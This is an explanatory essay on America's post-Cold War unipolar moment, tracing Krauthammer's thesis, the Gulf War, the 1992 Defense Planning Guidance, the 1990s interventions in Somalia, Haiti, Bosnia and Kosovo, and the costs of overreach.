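# America's unipolar moment after the Cold War and the costs of overreach

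## What unipolarity means, and the first claims of American primacy, 1989 to 1992

Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state has far greater capabilities than any other. For four decades after the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union were much more powerful than any other state, and each planned its security mainly around the other. The Soviet Union lost control of Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke up at the end of 1991, which left the United States without a rival of comparable strength.

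Many American officials and commentators came to believe that the United States could now reshape other states quickly and at low cost, by force if necessary. The ideas behind that belief took shape between the fall of the Berlin Wall and the end of George H. W. Bush's presidency in January 1993, and they had critics from the start. They matter for the history of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2026 war on Iran, and for the newer question of how a country far ahead in AI might treat others.

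### Resources and outcomes

A pole is a state that no other clearly outranks in power and that others must take into account when planning their own security. A bipolar system has two poles, a multipolar system has several, and a unipolar system has one, called the unipole. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, count a state as a pole only if it commands an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way and excels in every component of capability: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military strength and organizational competence. A rich state with a small army fails this test, as does a heavily armed state with a collapsing economy. They write that scholars largely agree that the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950, and one by the 1990s.

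The number of poles depends on how strong a state must be to count as one. A contributor to Foreign Affairs' *Brooks and Wohlforth and Their Critics* objects that historians never required poles to be equals. Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan counted as poles because other leading states had to take them into account in peace and could expect a hard fight from them in war. *Primacy and the Unipolar Moment* summarizes a 1999 argument by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who preferred the word "uni-multipolar". He argued that the one superpower needs help from some major regional powers to settle any large issue, though it can block what those powers try to do without it. Both writers dispute how much a lead is worth, but neither denies that the United States was the strongest state.

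Primacy means the position of being strongest, and also the strategy of staying so. A state can hold the position without making its preservation the aim of policy, and much of the quarrel of 1992 was about whether Washington should do exactly that. Hegemony is a further step: actual control or leadership over what other states do, which superior capabilities may or may not bring. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, draws the line sharply. If a unipole could control the external behavior of every other state it would have become a hegemon, and the system would be a hierarchy. Short of that, other governments keep a good deal of freedom, especially on matters they care about more than the unipole does. (Usage varies. Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), builds military and economic dominance into the meaning of "hegemony" and so calls the United States a hegemon outright.)

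These terms rest on a distinction between power as resources and power as influence. Anyone can count ships and economic output before a crisis, but whether another government will give way becomes clear only afterwards. That depends on how much the government cares, what it can endure, and what happens in the country if that government falls. Layne cites the strategists' saying that "the enemy has a vote". Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, concludes that preponderant military power "does not necessarily get states what they want". Still, as Layne acknowledges, the strongest state gets its way with others much more often than they get their way with it.

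Overreach means pursuing aims whose burdens outweigh their benefits, or that a state lacks the power to achieve. A state can therefore overreach even when it wins, if the victory brings less than was lost in achieving it. It can also overreach while spending little, if no amount of spending would have achieved the aim.

### How large the lead was

Analysts of unipolarity usually begin with output and military spending. Charles Krauthammer's *The Unipolar Moment* (1990), the essay that gave the period its name, put the American share of world gross national product at between 22 and 26 percent, roughly what it had been all century except just after 1945, when the other industrial countries were recovering from the war. Defense took 5.4 percent of American GNP, down from almost twice that under John F. Kennedy, and the Bush administration planned to cut it to 4 percent by 1995, the lowest level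 since Pearl Harbor.

The United States became the sole superpower around 1990 because its only military competitor collapsed, not because its economy had pulled ahead of the rest of the world's. It was then spending a smaller share of its income on defense than at any time in the Cold War's peak years, when the average was nearly 10 percent, according to Ikenberry and colleagues. This is a large part of why primacy looked cheap.

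The lead then widened. According to The National Interest's *Empire Falls*, the American share of world output rose during the 1990s. By Ikenberry and colleagues' figures, the United States accounted for 27.5 percent of world output at current prices and 46 percent of world military spending in 2006. Japan came second in output with 9.1 percent, and no other major power accounted for more than about 5 percent of military spending. Adjusting for what money buys in each country lowers the American share of output to 22.5 percent and raises China's from 5.5 to 9.7 percent. The military figure comes after the build-up that followed the attacks of September 2001, so it is an uncertain guide to 1991.

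Spending on military research is a steadier measure, since weapons take decades to develop. Over roughly thirty years, including the early 1990s, the United States spent more than three times as much on it as all European Union countries combined.

### The expectation of decline

Few people in the late 1980s expected an American era. In his widely read book *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy argued that great powers decline when their commitments outrun their economies. A state takes on obligations abroad while it is growing. When its share of the world's wealth later falls, the obligations remain, and defending them uses money it could have invested in its economy. Kennedy called this "imperial overstretch", and readers applied it to the United States. In *Choosing Primacy* (2018), a history of the Bush administration's strategy based on newly declassified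 records, Hal Brands recalls a joke of the time that the Cold War was over and Japan and Germany had won.

Politicians of both parties saw a smaller role for the United States. Bill Clinton remarked in 1988 that "we don't dominate as we once did". Jeane Kirkpatrick, a prominent conservative, wrote in 1990 that the United States should give up "the dubious benefits of superpower status" and become a normal country again. Harold Brown, a former secretary of defense, thought the country could cut military spending by as much as half if the Soviet threat kept fading.

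### Krauthammer's unipolar moment

Krauthammer disputed three common assumptions: that power would now spread to several centers, that Americans would unite behind an active foreign policy once anticommunism no longer divided them, and that the danger of war would shrink. He first made the argument in a lecture on September 18, 1990, less than seven weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and published it as an essay that winter, while the Soviet Union still existed.

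Krauthammer argued that only the United States had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means to be decisive in any conflict it chose to enter. Germany and Japan had money, Britain and France had some diplomatic and military reach, and the Soviet Union was losing every kind of asset it possessed. He called the idea that wealth automatically brings political influence "a materialist illusion", and cited as proof how quiet Bonn and Tokyo had been since August 1990. He thought no country would have joined the broad international front against Iraq without American "leading and prodding, bribing and blackmailing", and he called the result pseudo-multilateralism, meaning unilateral action made to look multilateral.

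He disputed Kennedy's thesis, arguing that the United States could afford its role abroad. He admitted that American secretaries "rattling tin cups" around the world to pay for the Gulf deployment had exposed a gap between the country's reach and its resources. But defense took 5.4 percent of national income, and that share was falling, so he argued that foreign commitments had not ruined the country. If the American economy was in trouble, he thought the causes were domestic: low savings, poor schools, stagnant productivity, entitlement programs that had nearly doubled in thirty years, and the tax cuts of the 1980s. He added that a trading nation benefits from its efforts abroad because it needs safe sea lanes and affordable oil.

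He was less sure that Americans would want the role, since isolationism came naturally to a country with two oceans and two friendly neighbors. He answered Kirkpatrick that the quiet nineteenth century had never been normal, because America had prospered under a peace kept by the British navy, which was no longer there to keep it.

In the most consequential part of the essay, Krauthammer predicted that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of missiles to carry them, would be the greatest single threat to world security for the rest of his readers' lives. He argued that because missiles could reach distant targets and these warheads were so destructive, even a small country with an imported industrial base could now endanger the whole world, which had been unthinkable fifty years before. He called such a country a "Weapon State". It had a shallow sense of nationhood,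 a state apparatus that dominated society (usually because oil revenue freed the rulers from needing taxes), and a deep grievance against the order the West had made. Iraq was the prototype, North Korea was a candidate without oil, and Libya might follow. He quoted Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, who expected more than two dozen developing countries to have ballistic missiles by 2000.

His remedy had three parts. Export controls would deny such states advanced technology. Those that armed themselves anyway would have to accept strict outside control or risk having others disarm them by force. Missile defenses would guard against any threats that the first two measures failed to stop. He argued that only the United States could lead this effort and that the alternative to unipolarity was "chaos".

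Krauthammer wrote that multipolarity "will come in time", perhaps in another generation. He expected American preeminence to last three or four decades if the economy held up and one decade if it did not. In a later essay, *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, he recalled that readers in 1990 had seen his thesis as "either wild optimism or simple American arrogance".

Krauthammer was right about the distribution of power, and earlier than most. He established that only the United States had the means to disarm a hostile state, and he put the cost of the whole policy at the size of the defense budget. The weakness in his argument is that he didn't estimate what it would take to disarm a government that refused, or to run the country afterwards. Those are questions about outcomes, which can't be answered by comparing resources. The Bush administration had to face them within months.

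### The Gulf War and the decision to stop

Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, sent his army into Kuwait on August 2, 1990. According to Brands, the United States aimed to protect Saudi Arabia and its oil, get Iraq out of Kuwait, and set a precedent. Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state, said, "This is the first test of the post [-Cold] war system." He feared that others would copy Saddam if the Iraqi leader got away with it.

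The United States sent nearly 550,000 personnel, 2,000 tanks, 1,990 aircraft and 100 warships. Its partners supplied another 270,000 troops, 1,100 tanks, 750 combat aircraft and 66 warships. Twenty-seven nations contributed forces. American diplomats subsidized Egypt and other key coalition members and persuaded the Soviet Union and China not to stand in the way. The partners also contributed $53.8 billion in money and goods toward the American bill of $61.1 billion, or about 88 percent. That share could support Kennedy's view, as a sign that the United States could no longer pay for its own wars. Brands reads it as evidence that other governments wanted American leadership enough to pay for it. Both readings fit the figure, but Brands's better explains why so many governments also sent troops.

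The coalition began bombing in mid-January 1991, launched its ground offensive in late February and stopped before the end of the month. Iraq had the world's fifth-largest army and more than 3,000 Soviet-designed tanks. American forces lost 148 people in combat. Monteiro uses this figure to show how little troop numbers mattered against the difference in technology and training. The more Iraqi ground troops fought in a battle, the more casualties the Iraqis suffered. The Americans had developed their precision-guided bombs, infrared sights and training methods for a war with the Soviet army in Central Europe, but used them against a much weaker opponent in open country. Cheney concluded that April that the United States was "the one real superpower in the world".

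Saddam nevertheless stayed in power. Bush chose not to send the army on to Baghdad and never made regime change (replacing a foreign government by force or pressure) an explicit aim of the war. Brands finds several reasons for this in the record.

Bush had several reasons for ending the Gulf War with Saddam still in power. Officials expected the Iraqi army to overthrow him, and had some intelligence to support this. Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, later recalled that "we genuinely believed" the size of the defeat would lead the generals to remove him. Bush also believed that the war had destroyed so much Iraqi armor that the country could no longer threaten its neighbors. The United Nations had authorized the liberation of Kuwait, and going further might have broken the coalition. Overthrowing Saddam might also have required a full military occupation, which nobody had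 planned, and Bush did not want "a sloppy, muddled ending".

The forecast was wrong. Elite Republican Guard divisions and much of Iraq's armor escaped. Shia and Kurdish Iraqis revolted, and the generals rallied to Saddam as the one man who could hold the country together. The administration declined to intervene, fearing that Iraq would break up or that Shia groups with Iranian backing would prevail. A State Department adviser remembered the worry as "a new Lebanon". The United States was left with the open-ended task of containing Iraq. It had kept most of its forces out of the Gulf before 1990, but now it stationed a sizable force there. Bush told European officials in April 1991 that Saddam was "sanctioned forever".

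One lesson of the war was that American forces could probably beat any regional army with few American deaths, since the fighting had been more one-sided than almost anybody expected. Another was that military victory didn't give the victors control of the political result. They had lost it within weeks, even after destroying much of Saddam's army, because it depended on what Iraqi officers and rebels decided to do. The people in charge in 1991 gave this second lesson heavy weight and, though they had just won, judged that governing Iraq was more than they wanted to attempt.

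### The Defense Planning Guidance

Since 1989 the administration had been looking for a military strategy that did not depend on a Soviet enemy. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had produced the "Base Force", a plan to cut personnel by about 25 percent while fixing a floor of military superiority below which the country "dare not go". Democrats wanted deeper cuts. Among their presidential candidates, Clinton proposed cutting military spending by a third over five years, and Jerry Brown by half. The Pentagon's policy office, under Paul Wolfowitz, set out to explain the purpose of the forces in the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that guides the armed services' planning and budgeting.

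The National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008) traces the text through its drafts. Abram Shulsky, a Pentagon official, wrote the overview for the first version in September 1991, when the Soviet Union was near collapse but still existed. He already called the United States "the world's sole superpower" and wanted it to stay a generation ahead in weapons. The draft that became notorious circulated in the Pentagon on February 18, 1992. Most accounts credit it chiefly to Zalmay Khalilzad, an aide to Wolfowitz's deputy Lewis "Scooter" Libby. The drafters opened with the collapse of the Soviet Union and the victory over Iraq, which they called "a defining event in U.S. global leadership" (The New York Times, *Excerpts From Pentagon's Plan*, 1992).

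MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992) reprints the core passages. The first objective was "to prevent the reemergence of a new rival", on former Soviet territory or elsewhere, that posed a threat on the scale of the Soviet Union's. The drafters therefore wanted the United States to keep any hostile power from dominating a region with enough resources to support a superpower: Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union or Southwest Asia. In the Middle East, the aim was to remain "the predominant outside power" and preserve Western access to oil.

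The drafters wanted the United States to remove the motive for rivalry as well as rely on force. It would lead in a way that persuaded potential competitors that they could protect their legitimate interests without a larger role, and it would take enough account of the other industrial countries' interests that they would not try to overturn the existing order. It would also deter competitors "from even aspiring" to a larger role, partly by keeping the ability to rebuild its forces so fast that no one could hope to overtake it. It would work with allies where possible but be ready to act alone.

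A recipient gave the draft to Patrick Tyler of the *New York Times*, who published it on March 8. Senator Joseph Biden called it "literally a Pax Americana". Patrick Buchanan, who was challenging Bush for the Republican nomination from the isolationist right, saw it as a formula for endless intervention where no vital interest was at stake. The historian John Lewis Gaddis was "a little surprised somebody would put this kind of thing down on paper". Krauthammer defended the draft, warning in a column quoted in Militarist Monitor's *1992 Draft Defense Planning Guidance* that the alternative was Japanese aircraft carriers in the Strait of Malacca and a nuclear Germany dominating Europe.

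The draft's aim of preventing a new rival applied to allies as well as enemies. The New York Times' *Senior U.S. Officials Assail Lone-Superpower Policy* (1992) quoted the Pentagon spokesman as saying that the aim was to stop "a hostile superpower". That fairly describes the passage on the first objective, but not the lines about industrial countries, which can only have meant allies such as Germany and Japan. According to the National Security Archive, the drafters also wanted to prevent purely European security arrangements that would undermine NATO. The White House saw the difficulty, and its staff prepared Bush to assure Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, that the United States wanted a stronger and more united Europe.

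Bush told the public that he had neither approved nor read the draft, and Cheney and Wolfowitz gave it to Libby to rewrite. Libby's group removed the sentence about a new rival. They replaced "rival" with "hostile power", and America's "preeminent responsibility" for righting wrongs with "U.S. leadership". They wrote more about allies, but kept the option of acting alone if the international response proved "sluggish, or inadequate". In May the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had dropped its goal of blocking new superpowers, but that same month Wolfowitz assured Cheney that the text "retains the substance you liked in the February 18th draft". Cheney published a version as the *Regional Defense Strategy* in January 1993, in the administration's last weeks, and few people noticed it.

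Wolfowitz's memorandum is strong evidence that the administration retreated only in its wording. Brands goes further and argues that the draft had reflected the administration's thinking all along. A Joint Chiefs paper of January 1992 already referred to forestalling any adversary "from competing militarily with the United States", and in March, during the uproar, Bush wrote to his aides that America must remain "the active leader of the entire world". Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, later called the draft "arrogant", but his staff cleared the revised version with minor edits. Brands thinks the strategy was reasonable. Layne and Schwarz (1993), in *American Hegemony–Without an Enemy*, criticized it but also saw continuity, arguing that the motive of American policy since the 1940s had turned out to be "more basic than the containment of its Cold War adversary". The continuity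 is probably real, since Brands and two critics of the strategy agree on it.

The 1992 text said, though, that America would not be "righting every wrong", and it would be a mistake to read it as a program for overthrowing governments. Bush had stayed out of the war in Yugoslavia, noting in his diary that "we don't want to put a dog in this fight", and Wolfowitz had said in 1991 that success in the Gulf was no "blank check to go around the world using force". Censors blacked out many pages before releasing the drafts, and the National Security Archive suspects, from a surviving phrase about "disarming capabilities to destroy", that some of those pages dealt with preventive action against other countries' weapons programs. A preventive war is one begun when no attack is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. The released text doesn't settle the question, but if the Archive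 is right, the planners were already close to Krauthammer's remedy for the Weapon State.

### Whether rivals would return

Kennedy had feared that the United States would exhaust itself, but the academic realists who took up the question in 1993 expected other states to resist it. Their theory starts from the absence of any authority above states. No government can be certain how the strongest state will use its power, so the others have reason to balance against it by building arms or alliances. They have this reason even if the strongest state behaves well, because its intentions may change while its capabilities remain.

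In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), Layne accepted that the United States was the only state with imposing strength in every category. Russia was formidable only militarily, and Germany and Japan only economically. He believed that the leaked draft reflected official thinking, and cited a 1991 Pentagon summer study that had defined a "manageable" world as one without any threat to America's role as a superpower. He thought such a policy could not work because new great powers would rise whatever Washington did. He expected multipolarity to return between 2000 and 2010.

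Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, did not accept that the world had become unipolar. He argued that bipolarity survived "in an altered state" because Russia could still look after itself and no new great power had yet appeared. But Russia no longer held the United States in check, and in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* Waltz expected other states, alone or together, to restore the balance. The candidates were Japan, China, and either Germany or a West European state. A united Europe, he wrote in a passage that *America and the Emerging Europe* quotes, would be "an instant great power", with nuclear forces able to survive an attack and strike back. But he doubted that Britain and France would give up their sovereignty, and thought Germany might find the life of a great power "more invigorating" than the compromises of union. He thought the candidates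 might become great powers in ten to twenty years, and accepted that the United States would lead for some years yet.

Khalilzad and his colleagues had in effect answered this argument before Waltz and Layne published it. They argued that if Washington protected other rich countries and helped them prosper, those countries would have no reason to challenge it. The two sides disagreed about whether states balance against superior power itself or against the way it is used. The evidence of 1990 to 1992 favored the planners. Kohl's government wanted American troops to stay in Europe, Poland and Hungary were asking about NATO membership by the spring of 1990, and America's partners in the Gulf War had paid most of its cost. Waltz could rightly reply that three years prove little. The theory doesn't specify how long balancing will take, which makes it hard to disprove. But Waltz and Layne had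 both put rough dates on their forecasts, and Layne conceded in 2006 that they had been wrong to expect a quick return to multipolarity, though he still expected rivals to emerge.

Monteiro observes that because most scholars in the 1990s expected unipolarity to be brief, they gave little thought to whether it would be peaceful, and in particular to how often the United States would be at war with states too weak to deter it.

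## Low-cost wars and terms set for Russia, 1993 to 2000

When Bill Clinton took office in January 1993, American troops were already in Somalia. Over the next seven years he sent forces to Haiti and Bosnia and led NATO into a war over Kosovo. None of these opponents could threaten the United States or had an ally willing to fight for them.

### What the interventions cost and achieved

The Pentagon reports an operation's "incremental cost", which is what it spends beyond normal pay, training and upkeep. In the table below, the Somalia and Haiti deaths come from the Congressional Research Service's *American War and Military Operations Casualties* (2020), and the costs come from its *Costs of Major U.S. Wars and Recent U.S. Overseas Military Operations* (2001). The last column shows whether RAND's *Outcome and Input Data for 26 Post-WWII and Post Cold War Interventions* (2020) judged each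 country to be at peace in 2017.

| | American presence | American deaths | Pentagon's extra cost | At peace in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 1992 to 1994 | 43, of them 29 from hostile action | $1.5 billion | No |
| Haiti | 1994 to 1996 | 4, none from hostile action | $0.8 billion | Yes |
| Bosnia | From December 1995; about 1,800 troops still there in early 2004 | None from hostile action | $8.9 billion by 2000 | Yes |
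| Kosovo | 78 days of bombing in 1999; about 2,100 troops still there in early 2004 | 2 during the bombing, neither in combat | $4.8 billion by 2000 | Yes |

All the Pentagon's peacekeeping and security missions from 1991 to 2000, including the air patrols over Iraq, cost $29.6 billion in 2002 dollars. That was a small sum for a great power, about a twentieth of the cost of the Vietnam War. Other agencies also paid part of the bill. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that all agencies together spent $6.6 billion on Somalia, Haiti, Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia between 1992 and 1995, and that only about half of it came from the Pentagon.

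George H. W. Bush had sent troops to Somalia in December 1992 to protect food deliveries during a famine and a civil war. In 1993 a United Nations force with American support went further and tried to disarm the militias and rebuild a government. That October, 18 American soldiers died after a raid in Mogadishu, the capital, and Clinton soon announced that the troops would leave. Somalia never became stable enough to hold an election. According to RAND Review (2005), for the rest of the decade the United States took great precautions to avoid casualties.

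The United States intervened in Haiti to restore Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the elected president whom the army had overthrown in 1991. The Haitians fleeing to the United States by sea amounted to only about two in every thousand inhabitants, but *America's Role in Nation-Building*, a 2003 RAND study, lists them as a major factor in Clinton's decision to intervene. The military rulers gave way without a fight in September 1994, Aristide returned, and the Americans handed over to the United Nations the following March. The study nevertheless calls Haiti a clear failure, although other RAND researchers later coded the country as at peace. The ratings differ because they are based on different aims. Aristide was back in office within weeks, but a working democracy did not follow, and income per head remained at about three-quarters of its earlier level.

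Bosnia's war among Serbs, Croats and Bosnian Muslims drove roughly a quarter of the population from their homes. In the late summer of 1995 NATO bombed the Bosnian Serb forces while Croatian and Bosnian government troops attacked them on the ground. That autumn the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia agreed to a settlement at Dayton, Ohio. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bosnia and Kosovo*, all three sides made American ground troops a condition of any peace. NATO's force of about 54,000 therefore arrived with their consent.

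Clinton said that American troops would stay in Bosnia for "about one year". In November 1996 he extended the mission to June 1998, and in December 1997 he extended it again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bosnia Stabilization Force (SFOR) and U.S. Policy*. NATO then tied its departure to political progress in Bosnia instead of a date. The fighting did not resume, and by 2002 income per head had risen from a third of its prewar level to almost 90 percent. The political results were poorer. RAND researchers think that the early national elections did harm by legitimizing the nationalists who had started the war.

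Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a large ethnic Albanian majority. Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, had revoked its autonomy, and in 1998 his forces answered an armed revolt by destroying villages and executing civilians they suspected of helping the rebels. NATO began bombing on March 24, 1999, to make him stop the ethnic cleansing and withdraw his forces. Peters, Johnson and colleagues (2001), in *Operation Allied Force*, note that the campaign was supposed to last a few days. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms after 78 days. William Cohen, the secretary of defense, and General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported to the Senate in *Kosovo After-Action Review* (1999) that the allies had flown more than 38,000 combat sorties without losing anyone in combat.

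The bombing did not protect the Kosovo Albanians while it lasted. By late May, 863,000 of them had fled the province and about 250,000 more had left their homes but remained inside it. After the Serbian forces withdrew, a NATO force moved in and the refugees could return. Kosovo received the second-highest aid per person of the countries that RAND compared, and it had the fastest recovery, regaining its earlier level of income within two years.

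In *Military Interventions by U.S. Forces from Vietnam to Bosnia* (1999), Nina Serafino of the Congressional Research Service compared nine American operations during the Kosovo bombing. Most observers counted three of them, Grenada, Panama and the 1991 Gulf War, as successes. Serafino explains that successful interventions mostly restored an order that had just been disrupted or that the public already supported. In Vietnam, Lebanon and Somalia, which most observers counted as failures, the United States tried to create or prop up a new order with shallow roots. Serafino put Haiti and Bosnia in between.

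The RAND study put more weight on effort. It concluded that time, troops and money mattered more than anything else the intervening governments could control, and that an enduring transition to democracy needed at least five years. It also argued that larger forces suffer fewer casualties, citing Bosnia and Kosovo, where the Americans had many troops per inhabitant and lost nobody in combat.

That last argument is weaker than it looks because it treats all 43 deaths in Somalia and all 4 in Haiti as combat-related. By the Congressional Research Service's breakdown, 14 of the Somalia deaths and all the Haiti deaths had other causes. Haiti therefore had a small force and no combat deaths, which doesn't fit the pattern. Local consent explains the record at least as well. Bosnia's leaders had asked for the troops, Haiti's rulers had stepped aside, and Serbian forces had left Kosovo before NATO's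 soldiers entered, while Somalia's militias were still fighting.

### The revolution in military affairs

Many American officers and officials attributed the low casualties to technology. They believed that a revolution in military affairs was under way, in which sensors, computer networks and precision weapons had changed what force could do. The defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich, writing in *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994), said that a military revolution happens when armed forces put new technologies into many of their systems and also change how they operate and organize themselves. He argued that forces that fail to adapt can decline quickly.

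According to *Officer Attitudes Toward the Revolution in Military Affairs*, the idea of such a revolution first appeared in Soviet military writings of the late 1970s, and the apparent ease of the Gulf War persuaded many Americans of it. From the mid-1990s the Pentagon made exploiting the revolution an explicit goal. *The RMA Debate*, written in the same decade, already describes the belief as conventional wisdom in the military and among outside experts.

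In the best-known account of how it would work, Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described a "system of systems" with three parts. Satellites, aircraft and drones would watch the battlefield continuously and in all weather. Computers and communications would turn the data into a list of targets and pass it on within seconds. Missiles and guided bombs would then hit those targets from a safe distance. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper of the time, such a system would provide knowledge ranging from automatic recognition of targets to an opponent's operational plans. In *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (1995), Owens wrote that the United States would be "the first nation to pass through the revolution".

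If this was right, force had become cheaper and safer for the country that owned the system, and its leaders could use it for aims that would never have justified a large war. When Colin Powell resisted intervention in Bosnia in 1993, Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the United Nations, asked him, "What's the point of having this superb military" if "we can't use it?" McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, cites the exchange as a sign of the period's mood. In his view, the Gulf War left American leaders with the illusions that air power and precision weapons could replace most ground troops and that foreign populations would welcome an American victory.

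Kosovo was the decade's best test of whether air power alone could win a war, and people drew opposite conclusions from it. The military historian John Keegan, until then a harsh critic of air power, wrote that Milosevic's surrender "proved that a war can be won by airpower alone". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Balkan Air War* quotes him with approval, but acknowledges that the allies planned the campaign poorly and began it with a "false expectation of quick success". Keegan's claim is hard to establish because by June NATO was also preparing a ground campaign, and Finnish and Russian negotiators were pressing Milosevic to settle, so the effect of the bombing can't be isolated.

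The campaign also strained the American military more than the lack of casualties suggested. The Pentagon did not class the war as a major one, yet its first review found shortages of electronic jamming and other key capabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The NATO Way of War* (1999). The review also concluded that the United States could not have conducted the bombing without direct help from its allies.

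Precision weapons had made it much cheaper to destroy anything that sensors could find and identify, such as a bridge, a power station or a tank in open ground. They were less useful against small groups of armed men going from house to house, as the refugee figures from Kosovo show. NATO also could not use sensors to predict how much bombing Milosevic would endure, and the forecast was wrong by about ten weeks.

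### How easy wars mislead

Even a careful observer can learn the wrong lesson from a run of easy victories. Suppose, for illustration, that limited air campaigns succeed 90 percent of the time and occupations 30 percent. The observer doesn't know these rates and starts with a uniform prior, treating every success rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely. The next five wars are all air campaigns, and all succeed.

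If the observer treats all wars as one kind, Bayes's rule gives a simple estimate of the chance that the next one will succeed. With *s* successes in *n* wars, it is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = (5 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 6/7, or about 86 percent.

This estimate is close to the true 90 percent for another air campaign, but nearly three times too high for an occupation. The arithmetic is sound and the evidence is accurate, but it was a mistake to put air campaigns and occupations in one category.

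An observer who kept occupations separate would have no evidence about them and would still estimate a 50 percent chance of success. That is also too high, but a single failed occupation would lower the estimate to 1/3, close to the truth. The same failure would lower the estimate of the observer who lumps all wars together only to 6/8, or 75 percent. It would take five failed occupations in a row to bring that estimate down to 50 percent.

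With an 86 percent chance of success, a war looks worthwhile as long as the loss from failure would be less than six times the gain from success, but with a 30 percent chance, the loss has to be less than three-sevenths of the gain. A government that believed the 86 percent figure could therefore overreach badly while thinking it was being prudent.

The record of the 1990s was more mixed than this. Somalia was a plain failure, but the long occupations in Bosnia and Kosovo kept the peace, so an observer in 2000 had some evidence about occupations, much of it encouraging. James Dobbins, a diplomat who had worked on several of these missions and then on the RAND study, recalls a common perception at the start of the new decade that American nation-building had been getting steadily better (Dobbins 2004). His own opinion was less cheerful, and he had already asked in an article why America's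 learning curve in the field appeared "so flat" (Dobbins 2003).

The decade's successful occupations had unusually large forces relative to the population, generous aid, and local leaders who had accepted the troops or withdrawn. An observer therefore needed to ask whether the next occupation would have these advantages too, not just whether the next war would be an air campaign or an occupation. Serafino had warned in 1999 that the perceived results of one operation usually influence the planning of the next, and that those perceptions may be wrong.

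There is another reason to distrust easy victories as a guide to what follows. The RAND study notes that Germany and Japan gave their occupiers little trouble after 1945, when years of total war had exhausted both populations. It suggests that the quicker and less bloody a victory is, the harder it may be to stabilize the country afterwards. This is a conjecture, since the study covers only seven cases. If it is right, precision weapons made wars easier to win but made the defeated countries harder to stabilize, and victory was no evidence of how stabilization would go.

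### Primacy that asked little of Americans

Stephen Wertheim, a historian at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *The End of Primacy Without Pain* (2026) that American politics settled in the 1990s on a bargain in which the country would "pay minimal costs to dominate a fundamentally unthreatening world". On this account, Americans accepted primacy because it required little of them, and they had never agreed to a demanding struggle against several hostile powers at once.

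In the 1990s, the United States would tolerate a long military commitment if it stayed cheap and nobody was shooting at the soldiers. The active-duty military shrank by a third, from about 2.05 million people in 1990 to 1.37 million in 2000, while its missions multiplied. Clinton withdrew from Somalia after one bad battle. Congress declared that ground troops should not stay in Bosnia indefinitely and capped spending on the mission for 1999, but it kept funding the mission. By the early 2000s, the United States was supplying only 16 percent of the peacekeepers in Kosovo and 16 percent of the money for reconstruction.

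It is harder to say whether the public refused to sacrifice more or was never asked to. RAND Review reports that Americans became less sensitive to casualties after the attacks of September 2001. Their tolerance for sacrifice seems to rise and fall with their sense of danger. This is compatible with Wertheim's account, in which an unthreatening world was half of the bargain, but it suggests that the bargain depended more on circumstances than on a fixed national preference.

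Wertheim is mainly concerned with the present. Many foreign policy experts now see grave threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In 2024 a commission created by Congress proposed raising defense spending from around 3 percent of national output to Cold War levels, which ranged from 5 to 17 percent, and admitted that this would mean higher taxes and cuts to Social Security and Medicare. Voters have shown little interest. Over the past decade, defense spending grew more slowly than the economy, even as Washington turned to face major rivals. Wertheim takes no position on how serious the threats are, but argues that the public's acceptance of primacy at its 1990s cost doesn't amount to agreement to pay what the country paid in the 1950s.

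McCallion argues that the same security that let the United States choose its wars also meant that most Americans had little at stake in them, so support for any single war was likely to shrink as its costs grew. The expectation of low costs could lead the country into a war, but it did not indicate how long the country would keep fighting if the costs turned out to be higher.

### Decisions made without Russia's consent

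In March 1999 the United States and its allies acted twice over Russian objections. On March 12 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO, which extended the alliance to Poland's border with Russia. Twelve days later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

The dispute over NATO enlargement goes back to the unification of Germany. In February 1990, during talks about NATO's role in a united Germany, the American secretary of state, James Baker, told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that the alliance's jurisdiction would not move "one inch to the east", according to War on the Rocks. The governments never turned the remark into a treaty commitment covering the rest of eastern Europe, and that July Gorbachev accepted that a united Germany could belong to NATO. Russians have often described the alliance's later enlargement as a broken promise.

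The historian M. E. Sarotte took the title of her book *Not One Inch* from Baker's phrase. The book draws on official documents, memoirs and her own interviews, as Herbst (2024) notes in a review. In an extract published by Literary Hub, Sarotte argues that the quarrel over NATO's future did much to make the post-Cold War order resemble the Cold War one, and to end hopes of cooperation "from Vancouver to Vladivostok".

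NATO enlargement differed importantly from the decade's interventions because the new members wanted it. Washington overrode Russia's wishes but granted those of the Poles, Hungarians and Czechs, whom Moscow had dominated until 1989.

Before Kosovo, the United Nations Security Council had authorized all four American uses of force since 1990, in Iraq, Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia, according to Serafino. Russia and China would not agree to force in Kosovo, as The Mobility Forum's *Operation Allied Force* records, and each had a veto. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defense or with the Council's approval, and NATO had neither justification. NATO argued that diplomacy had failed and that it had to halt a humanitarian catastrophe. NATO's *Operation Allied Force* (2024) still gives that explanation.

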